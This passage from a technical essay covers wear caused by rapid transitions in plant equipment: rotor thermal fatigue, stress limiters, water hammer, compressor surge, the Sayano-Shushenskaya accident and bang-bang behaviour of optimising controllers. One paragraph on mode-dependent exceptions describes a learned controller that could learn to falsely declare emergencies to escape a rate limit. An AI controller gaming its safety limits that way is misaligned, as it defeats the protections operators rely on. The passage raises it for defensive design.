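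Laboratory tests give a reason to be cautious about the charts. In *Development of thermal fatigue damage in 1CrMoV rotor steel*, Holdsworth, Mazza and colleagues (2007) put bars of a common rotor steel through simulated starts with a peak temperature of 565 °C. Every cycle had a mechanical strain range of 1.4%, but the temperature swing was 210, 420 or 520 °C. Swings of up to about 200 °C made little difference to the number of cycles before cracking, but larger swings reduced it. Designers have traditionally used tests at a constant temperature near the peak, which leave out this effect.

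With the larger swings, the main cracks grew from the middle of the bar outwards, and in a repeat test all the damage lay below the surface, where a surface inspection would have missed it. Heating always took 50 minutes, so the larger swings were also faster, and the tests cannot fully separate the effects of size and rate. Size is the more likely cause, because the machine imposed the strain and the bars, at less than 13 mm thick, were too thin for faster heating to create much of a temperature difference inside them.

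### A stress limiter at Połaniec

If the harm comes from stress, a controller can limit stress directly and let the rate vary. Dominiczak, Radulski and colleagues at Alstom, the manufacturer, describe such a device on the rebuilt turbines of a large Polish power station in *Thermal stress limiter for 13K215 steam turbine retrofit in Połaniec Power Plant* (2016). The design allows for 100 cold starts, 700 warm starts, 3,000 hot starts and 200,000 operating hours.

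It is hard to attach a sensor to the critical groove of a spinning rotor, so the limiter uses a temperature probe in the casing nearby. The limiter treats the reading as the surface temperature of a model cylinder, calculates the cylinder's average temperature, and derives the stress from the difference between the two. It then compares this stress with an allowable value that depends on the rotor's temperature.

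Below 60% of the allowable stress, the turbine can take on load at the full set rate. Above 60%, the limiter multiplies the rate by a factor that falls from one at 60% to zero at 100%. If the fall is linear, the turbine takes on load at half the set rate when the stress is at 80%. At 95% during heating, the limiter reduces the load by 10% per minute. It shuts the turbine down if the stress stays above 102% for more than five minutes or above 105% for more than one minute. If the rotor is cooling, the limiter shuts the turbine down immediately when the stress exceeds 105%.

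This produces a different path from a fixed rate limit. In one simulated cold start, the stress reached the allowable value after 100 minutes and stayed just under it until minute 180. Because the rate kept adapting to hold the stress constant, the start was close to the fastest the rotor could take. A fixed rate would have to be slow enough for the worst moment, so it would be slower than necessary the rest of the time.

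However, the limiter could slow the loading only while the turbine was controlling its speed or load. At Połaniec, the turbine switched to controlling steam pressure as soon as it connected to the grid, when the temperature differences between steam and metal were largest. The limiter could still calculate the stress, but it had no normal way to reduce it. The engineers added a rule that starts to hold back the turbine valves when the stress in the high-pressure rotor reaches 70%. In a recorded cold start with this rule, the load stayed at 24 MW for 28 minutes while the stress was about 76%.

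### What cycling costs

In *Power Plant Cycling Costs* (2012), Kumar, Besuner and colleagues at Intertek APTECH estimated the cost of this damage for the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). Intertek APTECH, an engineering firm, had studied several hundred generating units. The public figures are deliberate lower bounds, in 2011 dollars per megawatt of capacity. They cover maintenance and replacement parts but exclude startup fuel and lost production.

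| Type of plant | Hot start | Cold start | Load change at normal speed | Cost multiplier for a faster load change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large coal (subcritical) | $59 | $105 | $2.45 | 1.5 to 10 |
| Combined-cycle gas | $35 | $79 | $0.64 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Gas turbine derived from a jet engine | $19 | $32 | $0.63 | 1 to 1.2 |

The amounts are medians. For a 500 MW coal unit, they come to about $52,500 per cold start and $1,225 per significant load change. The small turbines are cheap to start partly because their makers designed them for frequent cold starts.

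These start costs combine the effects of temperature, pressure and wear at each plant's normal speed, so they don't show how much harm speed itself causes. Only the last column isolates speed, for load changes at 1.1 to 2 times the normal rate. By those multipliers, a faster load change would cost the coal unit between about $1,800 and $12,300. This column is also the weakest part of the evidence, because few plants had ramped faster than normal. Kumar and colleagues instead adjusted their damage models to produce the multipliers, which they marked as preliminary. The higher cost of faster changes is consistent with the physics, but the range is too wide to price any particular ramp.

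The same firm states in Power Magazine's *Make Your Plant Ready for Cycling Operations* that 60% to 80% of all power plant failures are related to cycling. The firm bases that figure on its own experience, and it sells studies of cycling costs. Cycling may have a modest effect on a plant's whole budget. The trade publication EC&M reports an NREL study in which the extra cycling caused by high levels of wind and solar power raised operating costs by 2% to 5% for the average fossil-fuelled plant.

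Some owners avoid the transition instead of slowing it. According to the Power Magazine article on cycling, many of the firm's clients have lowered the minimum load of their boilers to between 5% and 20% of capacity so that the equipment can stay hot overnight. This burns fuel but replaces a shutdown and a restart with a smaller change. A controller can find this option on its own only if its objective accounts for wear in some way.

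### Pressure surge in pipes

When a valve stops moving liquid, the liquid can damage the pipe within seconds. Engineers call this water hammer. If a valve at the end of a long pipe shuts instantly, the water next to the valve stops and compresses first, followed by the water behind it. The boundary between stopped and moving water travels upstream at the wave speed $c$, which depends on how much the water compresses and how much the pipe wall stretches.

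In a short time $\Delta t$, this boundary covers a length $c\,\Delta t$ and stops a mass $\rho A c\,\Delta t$, where $\rho$ is the density of the water and $A$ the cross-section of the pipe. If the velocity falls by $\Delta V$, the mass loses momentum $\rho A c\,\Delta t\,\Delta V$. The extra pressure $\Delta p$ supplies the impulse that stops it, which is $\Delta p\,A\,\Delta t$. Setting the two equal gives

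$$\Delta p = \rho\,c\,\Delta V$$

This is the Joukowsky pressure rise, named after the Russian scientist who studied it on Moscow's water mains in the 1890s. For water at 1.5 m/s and a wave speed of 1,200 m/s, the rise is 1,000 × 1,200 × 1.5 = 1.8 million pascals, or 18 bar.

A slower closure reduces the peak pressure at the valve only if it takes longer than the wave's round trip through the pipe. The wave travels to the reservoir at the far end, reflects, and returns to relieve the pressure. In a pipe of length $L$, this takes $2L/c$, or 5 seconds if the pipe is 3 km long. If the flow stops within that time, the valve is exposed to the full 18 bar, so a rate limit that lengthens the closure from half a second to four seconds does not reduce the peak pressure in that pipe.

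For a longer closure time $T$, and a flow that falls steadily to zero, Michaud's formula gives

$$\Delta p = \frac{2\,\rho\,L\,V}{T}$$

where $V$ is the initial velocity. Stopping the flow over 50 seconds causes a rise of about 1.8 bar, one tenth of the full value. The same valve on a 30 m pipe would need only half a second to get the same reduction. The permissible speed of the valve therefore depends mostly on the pipe it is attached to.

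When a valve on a long pipe closes at a steady rate, however, most of the drop in flow comes when the valve is nearly shut. While the valve is mostly open, it adds little resistance compared with friction in the pipe, so the first part of the stroke has almost no effect on the flow.

Consider a wave calculation for a pipe 0.5 m in diameter, where friction uses 95% of the driving pressure when the valve is fully open and the valve's open area is proportional to its position. If the valve closes at a constant 2% per second, it is half shut after 25 seconds, but the flow at the valve is still 97% of its original value. After 45 seconds, the valve is 10% open and two thirds of the flow remains. All of the remaining flow stops in the last 5 seconds, and the pressure rises by about 11 bar, six times the value from Michaud's formula.

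If the valve instead closes the first 80% of its stroke in 10 seconds and the last 20% in 40 seconds, the whole closure still takes 50 seconds, but the pressure rises by slightly less than 3 bar. About half of that rise is the ordinary driving pressure, which the valve must hold whenever it is shut. A limiter with one fixed rate produces the worse of these two strokes. A better limiter would allow fast movement while the valve is wide open and lower the rate limit as it closes.

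The pressure can also fall too far when a pump at the start of a pipe stops suddenly. A wave of low pressure travels along the pipe, and the water may boil at ordinary temperature, leaving a cavity of vapour. When the cavity collapses, the water columns on either side collide and cause a new pressure rise. A limit on the pump's speed command can prevent this in a planned stop, but not in a power failure, when the pump slows down whatever the controller commands. Pipelines need physical protection for that case, such as a surge tank or a heavier flywheel.

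### Compressor surge

A compressor moves gas from low to high pressure, but only above a certain flow. At a given speed, the pressure rise it can sustain increases as the flow falls, up to a peak. Below the flow at that peak, the gas no longer follows the blades properly and the compressor sustains less pressure. The gas can then flow violently back and forth, which is called surge.

Suppose a controller quickly closes a valve downstream of a compressor. Less gas now leaves the discharge pipe than the compressor delivers, so the pressure in the pipe rises. Working against this higher pressure reduces the compressor's flow towards the peak of its pressure curve. Once the flow passes the peak, the compressor can no longer hold back the gas it has already compressed, and that gas rushes backwards through the machine. This lowers the pressure in the pipe until the compressor can push gas forwards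 again. The pressure then rebuilds and the cycle repeats, often within a second or two, until conditions change. Each reversal shakes the blades and switches the direction of the shaft's axial load, which can wreck the bearings and seals. The machine also heats up as it compresses the same gas repeatedly.

If the final flow is below the compressor's minimum, closing the valve slowly delays surge but doesn't prevent it. The delay gives a protective loop time to respond. Most large compressors have a recycle valve that sends discharge gas back to the inlet to keep enough flow through the machine. The recycle valve must open quickly but can close slowly, so a symmetrical rate limit meant to smooth its command would disable the protection.

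A compressor can surge during a speed change even if both the old and new speeds are safe. The greatest pressure rise it can sustain falls roughly with the square of its speed, so a 10% cut in speed lowers that limit by about 19%. If the limit was 6% above the operating pressure rise before the cut, it ends up 14% below that operating value. The pressure in the downstream pipe must therefore fall too, but it can fall only as fast as gas leaves. With 50 m³ of pipework and 1 m³ of gas leaving per second, it falls by less than 3% per second even if the compressor delivers nothing. A controller that cuts the speed in 2 seconds will therefore probably cause surge, while one that takes a minute gives the pressure time to fall. A rate limit addresses this cause directly, but the right value depends on the volume of the pipework as well as the compressor.

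### Damage at the endpoints

Some damage depends on a machine's operating point and very little on how the machine reached it. A vessel above its rated pressure is overloaded no matter how slowly the pressure rose. Only a position limit or a relief valve prevents this.

Corrosion can also occur under steady conditions. The Power Magazine article on cycling describes boilers at low load whose metal becomes cool enough for sulphur in the exhaust gas to condense with moisture as sulphuric acid. Holding a boiler at minimum load overnight to avoid a restart can therefore corrode it, however slowly the controller reduced the load.

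Creep is the slow, permanent stretching of hot metal under a constant load. Grosso and colleagues put the creep life of the Vado Ligure turbine at 300,000 hours under normal conditions, so a year with 3,000 operating hours uses 1% of it. Under the Larson-Miller rule, a standard formula relating temperature to creep life, a part that lasts 300,000 hours at 540 °C lasts about 147,000 hours at 550 °C (with the usual constant of 20). An optimiser that raised the steam temperature by 10 °C to gain efficiency would therefore use up creep life about twice as fast, however slowly it made the change.

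Creep and fatigue also affect each other. Grosso and colleagues add the yearly damage from each, about 5% from starts and 1% from creep, and get 17 years until cracks form. Dominiczak and colleagues also add them, but their design rule caps the total at 75% to leave a margin. Kumar (2020), in *Update of Reliability and Cost Impacts of Flexible Generation on Fossil-fueled Generators*, warns that the two kinds of damage can combine to cause earlier failure than either would alone. In his example, a plant has used 40% to 80% of its design life through creep, with three to six starts per year. If its owner now starts it 50 times per year, components may begin to fail within two to six years. A heating rate that was acceptable when the metal was new may therefore be too fast after decades at full load.

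## When a slow transition is the dangerous one

Slowing a change reduces thermal stress and pressure surges, but it also makes the machine spend longer in each condition it passes through. If one of those conditions is itself harmful, a rate limit adds to the damage. A rate limit can also delay an emergency action that would make the plant safe.

### Critical speeds

The centre of mass of a rotor always lies slightly off its axis, so a spinning shaft pulls itself sideways once per turn. The shaft also behaves like a spring and has its own natural frequency. At a critical speed the two frequencies match, and each turn adds to the swing left over from the turn before. This is resonance. If a lightly damped shaft stays at exactly that speed, the size of the swing after $t$ seconds is approximately

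$$A(t) = \frac{\delta}{2\zeta}\left(1-\exp(-\zeta\,\omega\,t)\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the centre of mass and the axis, and $\omega$ is the critical speed in radians per second. The damping ratio $\zeta$ measures how quickly the vibration dies away by itself.

For a critical speed of 600 revolutions per minute (rpm) and a damping ratio of 0.005, the swing reaches 27 times the offset after one second at that speed and 61 times after three seconds, then levels off at 100 times. With an offset of 0.02 mm, the swing levels off at 2 mm, enough to make the shaft rub against its seals in many machines.

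A rotor that accelerates through the critical speed has less time to build up vibration. If it gains speed at a steady rate $\alpha$, in radians per second squared, and damping is negligible, the peak is

$$A_{max} \approx 1.47\,\frac{\delta\,\omega}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

At 60 rpm per second, the formula gives a peak of 37 times the offset for the same rotor, and damping makes the true peak a little lower. At 2 rpm per second, damping matters too much for the formula to work, but a numerical solution gives about 80 times the offset. A rate limit that cut the rotor's acceleration from 60 to 2 rpm per second would therefore more than double the peak vibration. Halving the peak takes four times the acceleration, and a heavy rotor may not have the torque for it. A quicker crossing still means fewer turns at high vibration.

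The safe rule is an exclusion zone around the critical speed with a minimum rate inside it. If the controller requests a speed inside the zone, the limiter holds the command at the near edge. If the request lies beyond the zone, the limiter first checks that nothing is likely to stop the rotor partway, then takes it across without a pause. The stress limiter at Połaniec, for example, can halt loading, and the same logic applied to speed could hold a rotor at its critical speed. The controller should therefore wait for the metal to warm before taking the rotor into the zone.

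### The rough zone of a Francis turbine

Large hydro turbines have a similar zone, but it depends on load because the grid fixes their speed. In a Francis turbine, water flows inwards through a ring of adjustable guide vanes, turns a bladed wheel called the runner and leaves downwards through the draft tube. The vanes make the water swirl, and the runner converts the swirl into torque. Near full load, little swirl remains when the water reaches the draft tube. At part load, the water is still swirling when it leaves the runner, and its core can twist into a corkscrew called a vortex rope. The rope circles the tube's axis and causes pressure pulsations throughout the machine.

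Федоров and Петреня (2021) explain in *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* that these pulsations can make the water in the draft tube resonate. Tests on small model runners barely reproduce such effects, so engineers usually have to find the rough zone by testing the full-size machine.

In *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), Engineering New Zealand's summary of a talk, the hydropower engineer Don Erpenbeck says that crossing the zone feels like an earthquake in the powerhouse. The zone typically lies between about 40% and 60% of full power. His rule is to go through "as fast as we can, and not too often". A rate limit conflicts with this rule because it slows each crossing, and it doesn't reduce the number of crossings.

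### Sayano-Shushenskaya, 17 August 2009

Sayano-Shushenskaya, on the Yenisei river in Siberia, is Russia's largest hydroelectric plant, with ten units of 640 MW each. Water Power Magazine gives the operating zones of Unit 2 from the official accident report:

| Load on Unit 2 | Status |
|---|---|
| 0 to 265 MW | Acceptable |
| 265 to 570 MW | Not recommended, with strong vibration |
| 570 to 640 MW | Acceptable |
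| Above 640 MW | Forbidden |

Almost half of the unit's range was therefore unsuitable for steady running. That summer the plant had begun using an automatic joint load control, which divided the required output among the units and reportedly changed their loads at 30 MW per second.

On the evening of 16 August, a fire cut the communication lines to the Bratsk hydro plant, and the grid dispatcher gave all of the region's load regulation to Sayano-Shushenskaya. Bratsk normally did 80% of it and Sayano-Shushenskaya 20%, according to JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the official findings. Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster* reports that dispatchers started Unit 2 at 11.14 p.m. and put it straight into regulation. They considered it the most reliable unit because of its recent repairs, and it became the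 lead unit.

Overnight the plant's output varied between 2,800 and 4,415 MW. The load on Unit 2 changed 12 times between midnight and 2.30 a.m. Федоров and Петреня, who both served on the official commissions, count five complete passes through the not-recommended zone that night and place the failure during the sixth. The unit carried 605 MW at 8 a.m. and 475 MW, well inside the zone, at 8.13 a.m. The plant's logs show that the joint load control had set it there to meet demand and that the staff did not object.

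Seconds later, the studs that held down the turbine cover gave way. Water lifted about 1,700 tonnes of machinery and flooded the hall, and 75 people died. The Investigative Committee of Russia, which prosecuted seven of the plant's managers and staff, puts the vibration at the turbine bearing at 840 micrometres, against a permitted maximum of 160. The other units had stayed at or below 200 micrometres in the preceding months.

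The unit had no automatic trip for high vibration. Power Magazine reports that its new vibration monitor was working but that staff were not allowed to rely on it until it was formally accepted. However, *Reflections on Russian Accident on August 17th 2009* (Kolesnikov, 2009), a set of slides for insurance engineers that draws largely on the official report, describes the monitor as out of service. When the owner rebuilt the plant, engineers made vibration monitoring part of the protection system, with three redundant channels.

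### Was the fatal change too slow or too fast?

The official explanation, from the safety agency Rostekhnadzor, is fatigue. In JEPIC's summary, the regulation task exceeded what the plant could do, the water pressure fluctuated, and the studs broke. The physical evidence for fatigue is good. A laboratory examined 49 of the 80 studs and found fatigue cracks in 41, which had spread through 65% of the cross-section on average. Six more studs had intact threads and had apparently lost their nuts. The agency also blamed faults in design, operation and repair, according to Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity*.

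Frank Hamill, an engineer at Bechtel, proposed a different cause in Water Power Magazine in 2010. He objected that fatigue explains why the studs were weak but not what threw the machine upwards, because the turbine's weight and the thrust of the water press the cover down while the turbine runs. He suggested that the unit suddenly lost its electrical load and that its guide vanes then closed too quickly. A cavity of vapour would have formed in the draft tube under the runner, as one does in a pipeline when its pump stops suddenly. When the cavity collapsed, the returning water would have struck the cover from below at about 8.5 m/s.

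The Joukowsky formula converts that speed into a pressure equal to that of a water column 780 m high. Acting on 49 m² of cover, this pressure gives an upward force of 38,000 tonnes. Hamill calculated that even 80 sound studs would fail at about 23,000 tonnes. He called the analysis speculative and the 38,000-tonne figure an upper limit. He estimated that such a cavity would require a full closure in less than about six seconds, but the actual closing time is missing from the published record. Hamill still had not found it when he wrote *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update*, after the accident's tenth anniversary.

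Erpenbeck objected that other devices should have kept the vanes from closing that fast, but he agreed with Hamill that the cracked studs still had a lot of strength and that something else must have triggered the failure. Representatives of the plant's owner concluded in 2015 that long exposure to high-frequency vibration had destroyed the studs, not a sudden blow. Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009) reports that, eight days after the accident, the head of Rostekhnadzor rejected a "hydraulic impact" as the cause, but that was more than a year before Hamill published his argument.

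Fatigue is well established as a cause of the weakness, but the final trigger remains uncertain, and the known forces aren't enough to identify it. Hamill estimates the ordinary upward force on the outer part of the cover at about 2,000 tonnes, and Erpenbeck at up to 6,500. If 74 studs each kept 35% of their cross-section, they could together hold about 7,000 tonnes, but only if they shared the load equally, which cracked studs rarely do. The sudden fall in output from 475 MW to zero could have started the accident or resulted from the machine breaking.

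*Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant* (Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev, 2021) describes another possible source of vibration. In its model, the turbine, generator and speed governor can oscillate together as one loop. These oscillations could have added to the fatigue but don't directly explain the upward force.

The two main explanations have opposite implications for a rate limit. If Hamill is right, the guide vanes needed a stricter limit on how fast they could close. But a stricter limit on load changes would have kept the unit in the rough zone for longer on every pass, which would have made things worse if the official finding is right.

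### Counting the crossings

Little direct information survives about how the joint load control handled the rough zones, because the official report was withdrawn within months. Kolesnikov lists several faults: the turbine's manufacturer had not approved the algorithm, nobody had set criteria for choosing the lead unit or for how long it should lead, and the algorithm ignored how each unit vibrated in its rough zone.

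The joint load control was conventional automation, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it learned from data. It allotted load without penalising the crossing, and an optimising controller whose objective ignores wear would do the same.

According to Kolesnikov, in 2009 Unit 2 entered the zone 232 times and spent a total of 46 minutes there, and Unit 4 entered it 490 times and spent 98 minutes there. (Федоров and Петреня count 210 crossings for Unit 2, apparently only those under the joint load control.) Both units averaged 12 seconds per visit. At 30 MW per second, crossing the 305 MW zone takes 10 seconds, so the average visit was already close to the shortest possible. The control could have substantially reduced the time in the zone only by sending the units into it less often.

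These figures also weaken the explanation that the crossings alone wore out the studs. Unit 4 crossed the zone twice as often and did not fail in this way. At 142.8 rpm, Unit 2 made about 6,600 turns in the zone in all of 2009, fewer than in one hour of ordinary running. The pulsations were stronger in the zone, and earlier years must have added to the damage, but Unit 2's high vibration outside the zone, which had been above 600 micrometres for a long period, probably contributed a large share. The crossings that night put extra load on a machine that should already have been out of service.

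A tighter rate limit would not have reduced the number of crossings by much. At 1 MW per second, each crossing takes about five minutes, so more than 280 a day are still possible. At that rate, six crossings would have kept the unit in the zone for half an hour instead of one minute.

A better division of the load could have avoided most of these crossings. If all nine running units had the same zones as Unit 2, the plant could have delivered any total from 2,850 to 4,260 MW without a crossing by running five units between 570 and 640 MW and four below 265 MW. That covers almost the whole range of the plant's output that night, and one unit would have had to cross to reach either extreme. This arrangement uses more water, because a turbine is inefficient at low load. Erpenbeck estimates an efficiency of only 50% to 60% at 200 MW and warns that smaller vortices between the blades also cause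 wear there. An optimiser that minimises water use without penalising crossings would therefore tend to choose the damaging arrangement.

A dispatcher can penalize each crossing or limit the number per unit per day. Either works better if the dispatcher also has the bounds of the exclusion zone. When Unit 2 was commanded to go from 605 to 475 MW, a limiter with an exclusion zone would have held it at 570 MW. The dispatcher would then have needed to get the remaining 95 MW reduction from other units. Without a signal that the limiter had intervened, the dispatcher would have kept commanding 475 MW from Unit 2, which would have stayed at 570 MW.

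The edges of the zone also move with the head, the difference in water level that drives the turbine, as Kuznetsov and colleagues show on a chart of load against head. On the day of the accident the head was 212 m. Kolesnikov notes that the design value was 197 m and that the higher level kept the turbine in the rough zone for longer. A limiter with fixed edges can therefore apply to the wrong range of loads when the reservoir is full.

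### Emergency moves

In a runaway reaction, heat speeds up the reaction, which produces more heat. Suppose the heat output doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. When the controller detects the problem, the reaction alone would warm the vessel by 6 °C per minute, and a cooling valve that is 20% open offsets half of that. Cooling rises in proportion to the valve opening, so the fully open valve could offset 15 °C per minute.

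If the valve opens at 2% per second, the cooling catches up with the reaction after about 10 seconds, and the temperature rises by only a quarter of a degree. If a limiter meant to protect the vessel from thermal stress allows only 0.1% per second, the heat output grows faster than the cooling from the start. Within about three minutes, the reaction produces more heat than the coolant could remove even with the valve fully open, and cooling can no longer stop the temperature rise.

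Emergency actions should therefore take effect downstream of the limiter. A trip, which is an automatic shutdown triggered by a protection system, can cut power to a solenoid so that a spring closes the valve, whatever command the limiter is sending. A spring-loaded relief valve opens without any command when the pressure is too high. Extra cooling can have its own valve, which the ordinary controller cannot throttle.

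An emergency move may still need its own rate limit. If a hydro unit suddenly loses its electrical load, it speeds up, and at Sayano-Shushenskaya an uncontrolled turbine could reach 280 rpm, almost twice its normal speed. The guide vanes have to close quickly to prevent that, but closing too quickly causes water hammer. Hamill calculated that a full closure in five seconds would raise the pressure in the supply pipe by about a third of the static head. Erpenbeck gives 10 to 15 seconds as a typical closing time. Builders of such plants set this limit with orifice plates that restrict oil flow to the vane actuators, so it applies even when the software has failed.

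### Exceptions and how a faulty command can use them

A single rate limit is therefore rarely enough for all circumstances. The simplest refinement is to set separate limits for increases and decreases, which standard limiters already allow. The governor in the model by Kuznetsov and colleagues has separate maximum speeds for opening and closing the guide vanes. A cooling valve might open at 10% per second and close at 2% per second, so that cooling arrives quickly and the vessel isn't exposed to repeated fast changes in both directions.

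A limit can also depend on the operating region, as in the two-speed closure of a pipeline valve. Hamill describes the hydro equivalent, a "cushion stroke" that slows the guide vanes over the last part of their closure. The turbine carries no load in that range, so the slow section doesn't affect its response to ordinary load changes, and operators have no reason to remove it. Limits can also differ between startup, normal running and shutdown.

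The objection is that each exception lets a faulty command escape the limit. If a noisy controller switches its request to the two-rate cooling valve between 30% and 70% every second, the valve rises quickly at each high request and falls only slightly at each low one. Within seconds it settles between 68% and 70%, although the average request is 50%. Here the noise at least leads to more cooling, but if the designer had made the wrong direction the faster one, the same noise would have pushed the plant towards danger.

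Exceptions that depend on the mode are riskier if the controller can select the mode. A learned controller that received higher rewards for fast moves could learn to declare an emergency whenever the normal limit would slow it down. Trial and error favours whatever scores well, so this could happen without any intention to cheat. Separate logic with its own sensors should therefore select the mode. The exception should also permit only one predetermined move, such as opening the cooling valve fully, and leave every other command under the normal limit.

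This is safer than letting the controller move freely during an emergency, but a failed sensor can still trigger the move. An unnecessary trip loses production and puts the metal through another thermal cycle. Voting among several sensors reduces false trips but adds equipment to maintain. Exclusion zones also need protection against sensor faults, because a false load reading could make the limiter move a machine quickly when it is nowhere near the zone.

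Operators can also create exceptions that no designer intended. Hamill reports in Water Power Magazine that operators at other hydro plants have altered the orifices in the oil system to speed up the guide vanes, so that the units would respond faster to load changes. Occasionally the water column in the draft tube then separated during a shutdown, with loud bangs, pressure spikes and sometimes damage to the machine.

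## Why optimisers make abrupt moves

The load control at Sayano-Shushenskaya had no penalty for crossing a rough zone, and an optimising controller's objective can have the same kind of gap even if its software and training are faultless. Suppose the objective counts the losses from running at each setting, such as energy use or lost product, but not the equipment life used up by moving between settings. A controller that always picks the option with the best score will then make a move of any size, at any speed, for any reduction in those losses, however small.

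### A switch that saves $20 and costs $60

In an invented example, a plant could save $5 of energy per hour by running at a different setting for four hours and then moving back. Jumping there and back saves $20 of energy, but the thermal stress uses $60 of equipment life. Ramping during the first and last hours saves only $15 of energy but uses just $10 of equipment life.

| Option | Energy saved | Equipment life used | True result | Score if only energy counts |
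|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the old setting | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Jump there and back | $20 | $60 | −$40 | 20 |
| Ramp for an hour each way | $15 | $10 | +$5 | 15 |

An optimiser with only energy in its objective makes the jump every time. If the opportunity comes up daily, the energy reports show savings of $7,300 a year while wear uses up $21,900 of equipment life. Only the gradual move saves money once wear is counted, but it scores $5 less on energy because the controller forgoes some of the saving while ramping. Leaving wear out of the objective therefore affects how the controller moves as well as whether it moves.

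A $10 move penalty on the round trip would not change the optimiser's choice, because the jump would still score 10 and the ramp only 5.

One published controller has an objective close to this. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, trained a controller to set the water flow through four chillers that cool nine university buildings. Its stated objective is to minimise electricity use. Over two months it used 66 MWh, against 92 MWh under the existing rules, a saving of 28%. The reward includes a minor term to discourage frequent switching, but the paper doesn't give its weight. The results cover energy, efficiency and operating limits but not the number of chiller starts, so nobody can tell from them whether the compressors paid for part of the saving. (The Google and Trane cooling trials, which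 a later section describes, rewarded energy alone.)

### Linear costs and bang-bang control

Some objectives make large jumps the best choice even when conditions barely change. Suppose a site needs 10 MW of heat and can make it from gas, electricity or any mix of the two. Let $u$ be the electric share, between 0 and 1, and let $p_g$ and $p_e$ be the prices of a megawatt-hour of heat from gas and from electricity. The cost per hour is

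$$C(u) = 10\,\big[\,p_g + (p_e - p_g)\,u\,\big]$$

This is a straight line in $u$, so its lowest point is at one end. If heat costs $40 from gas and $41 from electricity, the best electric share is zero. If the electric price falls to $39, the best share is one, and the command crosses its whole range to save $10 per hour. Engineers call a rule that jumps between the limits "bang-bang control".

The same thing happens in plants that take time to respond. Let the plant's state $s$ change at the rate $f(s) + g(s)\,a$, where $a$ is a command between −1 and 1, and let the reward $r(s)$ depend only on the state. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, the best command at each instant maximises

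$$r(s) + p\,\big[f(s) + g(s)\,a\big]$$

Here $p$ is the value of a small increase in the state. The command appears only in the term $p\,g(s)\,a$, which is again linear in $a$. The best command is therefore 1 when $p\,g(s)$ is positive and −1 when it is negative.

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) sets out this derivation and shows how a penalty on the command changes the result. A penalty proportional to the size of the command only adds zero to the possible best commands, so the command still jumps. Including a fuel cost that rises linearly with the command therefore doesn't smooth it. If the penalty is $a^2$, the best command is $p\,g(s)/2$, up to the limits, and it changes smoothly as conditions change. Even the squared penalty depends on the size of the command and not on how much it moves, so a valve held wide open all day would incur the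 largest penalty while causing no wear from movement.

Seyde and colleagues then tested how much learned controllers need the values between the extremes. They used four learning algorithms on eight simulated tasks, most of which involved robots walking or running. They replaced the usual controller, which can choose any value, with one limited to the two extremes for each motor. It generally scored about as well. On several tasks, the unrestricted controllers also learned to choose the extremes. This fits the theory, since six of the eight tasks did not penalise the command. The simulated bodies also smoothed the switching, and their motors could not wear out.

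*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) builds on this result with a learner that starts with only the extreme commands and adds finer ones where its value estimates suggest they would help.

Other recent experiments show that the training method, as well as the task, can cause extreme commands. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, studied a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles, in which 89% of the commands were within 5% of a limit. They linked this to a common training bonus for random variation, which keeps the learner trying new commands. The software first produces a number with no limits, then fits it into the permitted range. In a version that used a smooth curve for the fitting, 71% of commands were near a limit when the bonus applied to the number before fitting. The share was 30% with no bonus and 19% when the bonus applied to the final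 command.

The choice of algorithm can matter even more. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. For a humanoid in a maze, 0.7% of commands were near their limits with one algorithm and 92.3% with the other. An engineer who finds a learned controller issuing commands at its limits should therefore not assume that the plant requires them.

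Extreme commands may also gain very little. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) trained a standard learner to bring a simulated cart to rest at a target as quickly as possible. The fastest solution is full thrust one way, then full thrust the other way. The learner used at least 90% of full thrust in only about a third of its steps, but it took 31.6 steps on average, about 4% more than the fastest solution's 30.3. When Shamass changed the training so that the command stayed near a limit in 99% of steps, the cart reached the target in only 2% of trials, because the controller no longer switched direction at the right time. In this very simple task, the timing of the switch mattered far more than the use of extreme commands.

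### Near-ties and sensor noise

When two settings are almost equally good, small measurement errors can determine which one the controller picks. Suppose setting A costs $0.10 per hour less than setting B, but sensor noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of $0.50 per hour to the controller's estimate of the difference. If the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, the controller picks the worse setting 42% of the time. If it decides every 15 minutes, it will switch about 47 times a day.

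At $30 of equipment life per switch, half the cost of the earlier round trip, this switching uses about $1,400 of equipment life a day. Always choosing correctly would gain at most $2.40 a day. Even if the true difference were $1 per hour, the controller would switch about four times a day. Noise that drifts slowly would cause fewer switches, because successive errors would be similar.

A rate limit does little to reduce the number of switches. At 2% per second, a full-range move takes 50 seconds, so the controller can still complete each of those 47 switches before its next decision. Each switch would be gentler, but preventing most of them would require a deadband or a minimum time between switches.

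A neural network's output usually changes continuously between two settings, but the slope can be so steep that a small change in a reading causes a large change in the command. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) attributes the rapid oscillation of learned controllers to this sensitivity and, citing earlier work, warns that the oscillation can greatly shorten the life of components. Smoothing methods, which the next section covers, are designed to flatten the slope.

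Switching can also happen without noise. If $p\,g(s)$ is exactly zero, the earlier formula doesn't determine the command, and the best choice may be a steady value between the extremes. Seyde and colleagues note that a controller confined to the extremes may then have to switch back and forth endlessly to achieve the same effect, which engineers call chattering. A digital controller can switch at most once per step, so a shorter step allows more frequent switching and more wear.

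### Random moves during learning

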